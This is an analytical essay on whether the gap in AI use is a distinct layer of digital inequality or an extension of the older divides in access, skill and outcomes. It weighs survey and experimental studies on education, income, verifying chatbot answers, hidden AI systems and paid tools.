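Researchers disagree about what kind of inequality the AI divide is. Wang, Boerman and colleagues (2024), in *The artificial intelligence divide*, follow a 2020 definition by Carter and colleagues that makes it part of the digital divide, with the same levels of access, skill and outcomes. Zhang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Divide in Undergraduate Education*, place it after the divides in access and literacy, as a stage of its own. The argument for a distinct layer has three premises:

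1. Groups differ in how much they use AI even when all of them have the internet.
2. Earlier gaps in access and skill do not explain the difference.
3. The difference causes inequalities that the internet divide does not.

The conclusion that the AI divide is a distinct layer of inequality depends on all three points. If internet skill explained who uses AI, the AI gap would be an old inequality extended to a new product. If the gap had no consequences of its own, it would matter little more than a gap in smartwatch ownership.

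### Gaps among people who are online

There is strong evidence that AI use differs among people who have the internet. The Census Bureau's June 2025 survey was online, yet it still found wide gaps by education and income. Ford and Ford found that living in a metropolitan area, the traditional sign of good infrastructure, made no significant difference to AI use after adjustment. In *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026) surveyed a panel of 12,224 US residents twice, a year apart, and found gaps by age, gender, education and income that did not seem to be shrinking and in many cases seemed to be growing.

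The first premise is therefore true, but it is also true of many other products. Upper-income Americans are more likely than lower-income Americans to own smartwatches and smart speakers, but people don't generally call either gap a new layer of inequality.

### Whether internet skill explains the gap

The second premise is harder to test because it requires measuring internet skill and AI use in the same people, which few studies do. Suppose that 80% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates are skilled internet users, and that 70% of skilled users and 30% of everyone else use AI, whatever their schooling. AI use would then be 62% among graduates and 46% among non-graduates, and internet skill would account for the whole gap. To rule this out, researchers have to compare graduates and non-graduates with equal internet skill.

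Angrisani and colleagues found that people with above-median internet literacy were more likely to use chatbots. They link gaps in AI use to income, occupation and digital skills, but also to personal traits such as openness to new experiences and political leaning. Earlier inequalities therefore probably explain part of these gaps. The personal traits don't reflect access or skill, but they may not be specific to AI either, since people who like new experiences may also have gone online early.

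The most detailed comparison of internet and AI skills is *Digital Competence of Dutch people based on skills, knowledge and performance* (van Oosten, Korderijnk and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of 2,417 people aged 10 to 94 in the Netherlands in the winter of 2024 to 2025. Participants rated their own skills in eleven areas, answered knowledge questions and took short practical tests. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated themselves 4.66 on average for finding information online and 2.46 for generative AI. Ratings differed a lot by education for AI but little for finding information.

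This seems to support the second premise, since people who rate their own search skills equally rate their AI skills differently. But in the practical tests and knowledge questions, some ordinary internet skills were just as unequal as AI skills.

| Test or question | Low education, correct | High education, correct | Point gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit a Google search to Dutch sources | 14% | 48% | 34 | 5.7 |
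| Pick out AI-generated images among four photos | 29% | 69% | 40 | 5.4 |
| Know that a web shop is not safe just because it takes iDeal, a Dutch payment system | 52% | 79% | 27 | 3.5 |
| Recognise the icon that certifies a safe web shop | 43% | 53% | 10 | 1.5 |

Almost everyone (96%) could type a query into Google, so people's search skills look equal if researchers ask only about that. The gap in a harder search task was about as large as the gap in spotting AI images. Even after adjusting for self-rated search skill, any remaining gap in AI use could still come from differences in internet skill that the ratings missed, because nearly everyone gave themselves top marks.

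Van Oosten and colleagues also found that answers about generative AI formed a category separate from the other ten. But answers about online manners and about saving energy each formed their own category too, and few people regard those topics as separate divides.

Differences in who rates themselves highly are better evidence for the second premise. People who needed help with reading rated themselves lower at finding information (a correlation of −0.29), but hardly lower at generative AI (−0.09). Students rated themselves lower than others at finding information (−0.16) but higher at AI (0.17). So AI skill does not simply follow internet skill, although AI looks like the more equal technology for poor readers. Van Oosten and colleagues suggest that some of these readers use chatbots to write emails or simplify difficult texts.

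### Five groups of Dutch users

Wang and colleagues came closer to holding an older skill constant. They surveyed 1,088 Dutch people over 16 in June 2021, before ChatGPT, so "AI" meant the systems that choose which news and entertainment each person sees online. Participants answered four factual questions about these systems, rated their own skill at dealing with them, such as turning personalisation off, and said how much they liked them. Wang and colleagues then used latent class analysis to group people with similar answers.

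| Group | Share of sample | Knowledge (1–5) | Skill (1–5) | Attitude (1–5) | Average age | Low education | High education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average users | 43.9% | 3.78 | 2.43 | 2.73 | 49 | 15.7% | 46.8% |
| Expert advocates | 24.7% | 4.50 | 4.01 | 3.41 | 42 | 8.9% | 59.1% |
| Expert sceptics | 15.2% | 3.93 | 2.59 | 1.00 | 56 | 22.4% | 44.7% |
| Unskilled sceptics | 9.3% | 2.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 62 | 42.4% | 23.2% |
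| Neutral unskilled | 6.8% | 3.22 | 1.00 | 2.61 | 58 | 41.7% | 34.7% |

The "expert sceptics" differed from average users in disliking AI, but not significantly in knowledge or skill, so the name overstates their expertise.

Wang and colleagues next predicted which group each person belonged to from gender, age, education and self-rated skill at protecting privacy online, which is an ordinary internet skill. Each extra point on the five-point privacy scale multiplied the odds of being an expert advocate, rather than an average user, by about ten. Education no longer made a significant difference to who was an expert advocate once privacy skill and age were held constant. However, people with low education still had 3.4 times the odds of being unskilled sceptics, and 2.5 times the odds of being in the neutral unskilled group, compared with highly educated people.

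The Dutch results therefore support the second premise only in part. Privacy skills, an older set of skills, account for much of the educated advantage among the most competent users, but something else holds back the least competent. Privacy is only one part of internet skill, and a better measure of internet skills might explain more. The results also concern recommendation systems, which people encounter whether or not they want to, whereas they have to choose to use a chatbot. A second survey five months later found both unskilled groups and the expert sceptics again, but not the other two groups, so the finding about the least competent users is more reliable than the one about the most competent.

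### Whether AI has consequences of its own

The third premise has the least evidence. By the end of 2024, the pay of Danish office workers who used chatbots had not risen relative to that of non-users. In the Kenyan trial, an AI assistant widened the gap between strong and weak businesses whose owners all had access to the assistant. But this is not a gap between social groups, so the trial cannot show that AI made educated or wealthy people pull ahead.

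Ford and Ford argue that governments treated broadband as good in itself, whereas using AI more can leave a person worse off. The same chatbot may speed up a skilled worker's research but let a student skip the effort needed to learn. They conclude that programmes to spread AI should specify which uses they promote and for whom, and that schools may sometimes need to limit its use. If they are right, the group that uses AI more is not always better off. But Ford and Ford also associate broadband with mental health problems, political polarisation and misinformation, so the internet had harmful uses too. The third-level divide already covers unequal harm as well as unequal benefit.

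Supporters of a separate layer therefore need to point to something about AI that the three levels leave out.

### Answers that users have to judge

One possible reason to treat the AI divide as a distinct layer of inequality is that AI users have to judge information instead of finding it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective* (Morisco, 2026) builds on the hypothesis of Tichenor and colleagues that educated people absorb new information faster. A search engine leads people to existing sources, while a chatbot writes an answer that may not come from any identifiable source. Morisco assumes that educated people are more likely to question such answers and less educated people more likely to accept them, which would produce a "generative AI knowledge gap" even if everyone used chatbots equally. The paper is conceptual and has no data.

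People had to judge information from newspapers and websites long before chatbots, so Morisco's case is stronger if judging is harder with AI. A page of search results names ten publishers, which gives readers clues about whom to believe, while a chatbot gives one fluent answer. That difference has narrowed as chatbots have begun to search the web and attach links, but some people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) said the links had led them to websites that were fake or did not exist.

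Morisco's assumption about education is testable, but research on how people check AI answers has mostly looked at other traits. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025. Only 39 said they never checked answers and 14 said they always did. The other 947 could differ widely in how often they check, and people may overstate how often they do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 11% of participants said they did not check at all, mostly because they lacked knowledge of the subject. Such knowledge is different from general schooling, since a plumber may spot a chatbot's mistake about pipes that a history professor would miss.

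For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, along with a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could consult any website, and a browser extension recorded which ones they opened.

Most of the 199 participants were consistent, with 82 looking at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. They were not detectably more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more checked ordinary websites less. Participants who knew more about chatbots did not check significantly more often, but they were more likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

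Yazan and colleagues recorded participants' education but left it out of their models, partly because it was correlated with age. They could use these data to test Morisco's assumption, though not very precisely, because two-thirds of participants had a degree.

Two other studies suggest that expertise and feedback help people resist wrong advice from an AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online crowd workers judged questions about tutoring with help from an AI. When the AI gave only its verdict and the verdict was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and crowd workers 76%, so professional experience helped only a little. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people who used the same assistant repeatedly learned to discount its bad advice only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without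 that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

None of these experiments compares people with different levels of education. If graduates do better, it may be because they know more about the subjects they ask about, or because they find out sooner at work when an answer was wrong. Researchers could test for a difference directly by giving graduates and non-graduates with the same subject knowledge a mixture of right and wrong answers and recording which ones they checked.

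### AI that works unseen

People can also benefit or suffer from AI without knowing it is there. Wang, Zhou and Liu (2026) argue that this makes AI a new form of digital inequality, because researchers who study access, skill and outcomes tend to assume that people know they are using a technology. They analysed a 2022 Pew survey of 10,087 US adults. People with more education or income were better at recognising where AI was in use, according to the publisher's summary, *Rich more likely to use AI study finds*. Education mattered more than income for how much people used AI. Feeling familiar with AI predicted this awareness better than using it did. Wang, Zhou and Liu give the example of job applicants who know that employers screen applications with AI and can adapt their CVs, while others lose out without realising why.

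Ford and Ford call Wang, Zhou and Liu's findings questionable, though perhaps correct in direction. The survey question about AI use offered no option for people who had never used it, and the analysis treated ranked categories, such as income brackets, as continuous numbers.

Other evidence confirms that many people do not notice AI. Van Oosten and colleagues found that about two-thirds of Dutch people knew that social media and search engines use AI to personalise what they show. Only a fifth knew that news sites do, and awareness was low among people over 65 and people with little education. *Close Encounters of the AI Kind*, from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, notes that chatbot technology is now built into email, word processors and social media.

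Hidden AI systems are more plausibly a new source of inequality than differences in people's ability to judge AI answers, because they can disadvantage people who don't use AI themselves. But hidden systems are older than generative AI. Lenders and advertisers were already scoring people by computer, and Wang, Boerman and colleagues cite researchers who had by 2021 described unequal awareness of algorithms as a new type of digital divide. Many of the systems that Wang, Zhou and Liu mention, such as film recommendations, are not generative AI either. Nobody has yet measured how many jobs or loans people lose because they do not know that AI is judging them.

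### Practice, price and agents

If using AI makes people better at it, an early lead could grow through practice alone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* makes this argument from Anthropic's finding that experienced users succeed more often. It describes "AI fluency" as a new form of economic inequality and says the real divide is between experienced users and newcomers. The finding may instead reflect more capable people signing up earlier. Even if practice explains it, a growing skill gap would not be unique to AI. University of Twente's *Social inequality on the internet also on the increase* (2014) reports that the gap in internet skills between more and less educated Dutch people had grown in recent years, although 97% of the population was online.

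Price may matter in a new way with generative AI because a more expensive model may give a better answer to the same question, whereas a faster internet connection only loads the same page sooner. But people have long paid for better information, such as legal databases and private tutoring, and free chatbots are good enough for most everyday purposes.

AI agents are the strongest case for treating the AI divide as a distinct layer of inequality. Suppose two people are looking for a flat in a city where landlords accept the first suitable applicant. One has an agent that watches the listings all day and applies within a minute, and the other searches after work. The second person loses the flat despite having internet access and using it well. However, wealthy people have always been able to hire assistants, and cheap agents could give the same help to many more people. Whether agents widen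 or narrow the gap will depend on who gets them.

### The case for an old divide

The opposing view is that generative AI has extended an old inequality to a new tool. The simplest evidence is that mostly the same people lag. Older and less educated people were behind with the internet, with recommendation systems in the 2021 Dutch survey, and with chatbots in almost every survey since. If the same groups fall behind with each new technology, the cause is probably their circumstances.

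Ford and Ford see the AI divide as a problem of human capital and identify education as its cause. Alexander van Deursen, who studies digital inequality at the University of Twente, takes a similar view of the digital divide in general. In the university's *The digital society not for everyone* (2024), he says that laptops and training are a good start, but that critical skills and traditional literacy are more essential than ever. On this account, teaching people to read well would do more to reduce the AI divide than teaching them to use ChatGPT.

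The Dutch evidence on reading fits this only partly, since poor readers rated themselves much lower at arranging official business online (−0.39) but hardly lower at AI. The subject people study may also matter as much as how long they study. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 301 undergraduates at Nanjing University, one of China's leading universities, and found that students in the main science departments rated their AI skills higher than students in the humanities and social sciences did. The difference may partly be one of confidence.

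Defenders of the old-divide view can also answer Morisco that researchers treated judging what one reads as part of the second-level divide well before generative AI chatbots existed. In *Internet skills and the digital divide*, van Deursen and van Dijk distinguished the skills of operating a browser and navigating websites from those of finding information, evaluating it and using it to reach a goal. Their Dutch participants were good at the first group of skills but much weaker at the second, and education contributed to every skill.

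A stronger version of the opposing view is that social groups differ little in the first place. For *From AI Access to AI Influence*, Laor (2026) surveyed 515 people in Israel about using AI to follow the news. Older people, women and people with less education reported somewhat more use, the reverse of the usual pattern. Income had no consistent effect, and demographic traits together explained only a small part of the variation.

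That finding is weaker than it seems, because a trait can predict individual use poorly even when use differs widely between groups, as it does between occupations. Ford and Ford's model of who uses AI has a pseudo R² of 0.135, even though the same data contain a 38-point gap by education. Pseudo R² is a rough measure of how well the recorded traits predict use, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Laor's results also count against the claim that the same groups always lag, because in Israel those groups were slightly ahead in this one use.

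Two inequalities can overlap and still be distinct. Poor people tend to have worse housing and worse health, but it is useful to measure the two separately because one can improve while the other does not. The same could become true of internet skills and AI use. So far, however, there is much less evidence that the AI divide has separate effects than that it has the same causes as earlier digital divides.

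### Four hard cases

The definitions of the AI divide differ most over people who do not fit the usual picture of a user or a non-user.

| Person | Divide in who uses AI | Divide in judging answers (Morisco) | Divide in noticing AI (Wang, Zhou and Liu) | Three levels of the digital divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled internet user who refuses AI | Behind | Not behind | Not behind | Behind in adoption, by choice |
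| Daily user who believes wrong answers | Ahead | Behind | Not behind | Behind in skill, perhaps in outcomes |
| Retiree who reads AI summaries in search results without knowing it | Counts as a non-user | Depends on whether she checks | Behind | Has access, lacks a skill |
| Two students, one with a free tool and one with a paid one | Equal | Equal | Equal | Unequal in quality of access |

A translator might try chatbots, dislike them and work without them. A survey of AI use would count her as a non-user, like someone who has never heard of ChatGPT, though she may know more about AI than most users. Her refusal is a disadvantage only if she loses something by it, such as clients who want faster work. If her clients replace her with a chatbot, AI has harmed her, but using it herself might not have prevented that.

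The opposite case is the daily user who believes wrong answers. He ranks at the top in surveys of use, but he may be worse off than if he had never started. He may also never find out, like the participants who kept trusting an assistant that was always wrong. In a January 2025 survey of 500 American users by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on a chatbot. That figure leaves out users who had not discovered their mistakes. Morisco's definition fits this case well, but so does the second-level divide, which has covered unequal skill since 2002.

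The retiree is the hardest to place in the existing levels. Pew's February 2026 figures imply that at least 15% of Americans aged 65 and over knowingly read AI search summaries without using a chatbot. Someone who takes a summary for an ordinary search result will tell a survey that she does not use AI. She needs no skill to benefit when the summary is right, but she does not know that she has a particular reason to be careful in case it is wrong. The internet had a milder version of this problem, as when people mistook advertisements for search results, but they could still see whose website they had reached.

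Two students may have the same laptop, internet connection and skill, but one pays $20 a month for a stronger model. Most definitions of the AI divide don't cover this difference, though it would fall under quality of equipment in DiMaggio and Hargittai's 2001 list of digital inequalities. It matters most if the students compete for the same grades or jobs. Their university could easily remove it by buying the paid version for both.
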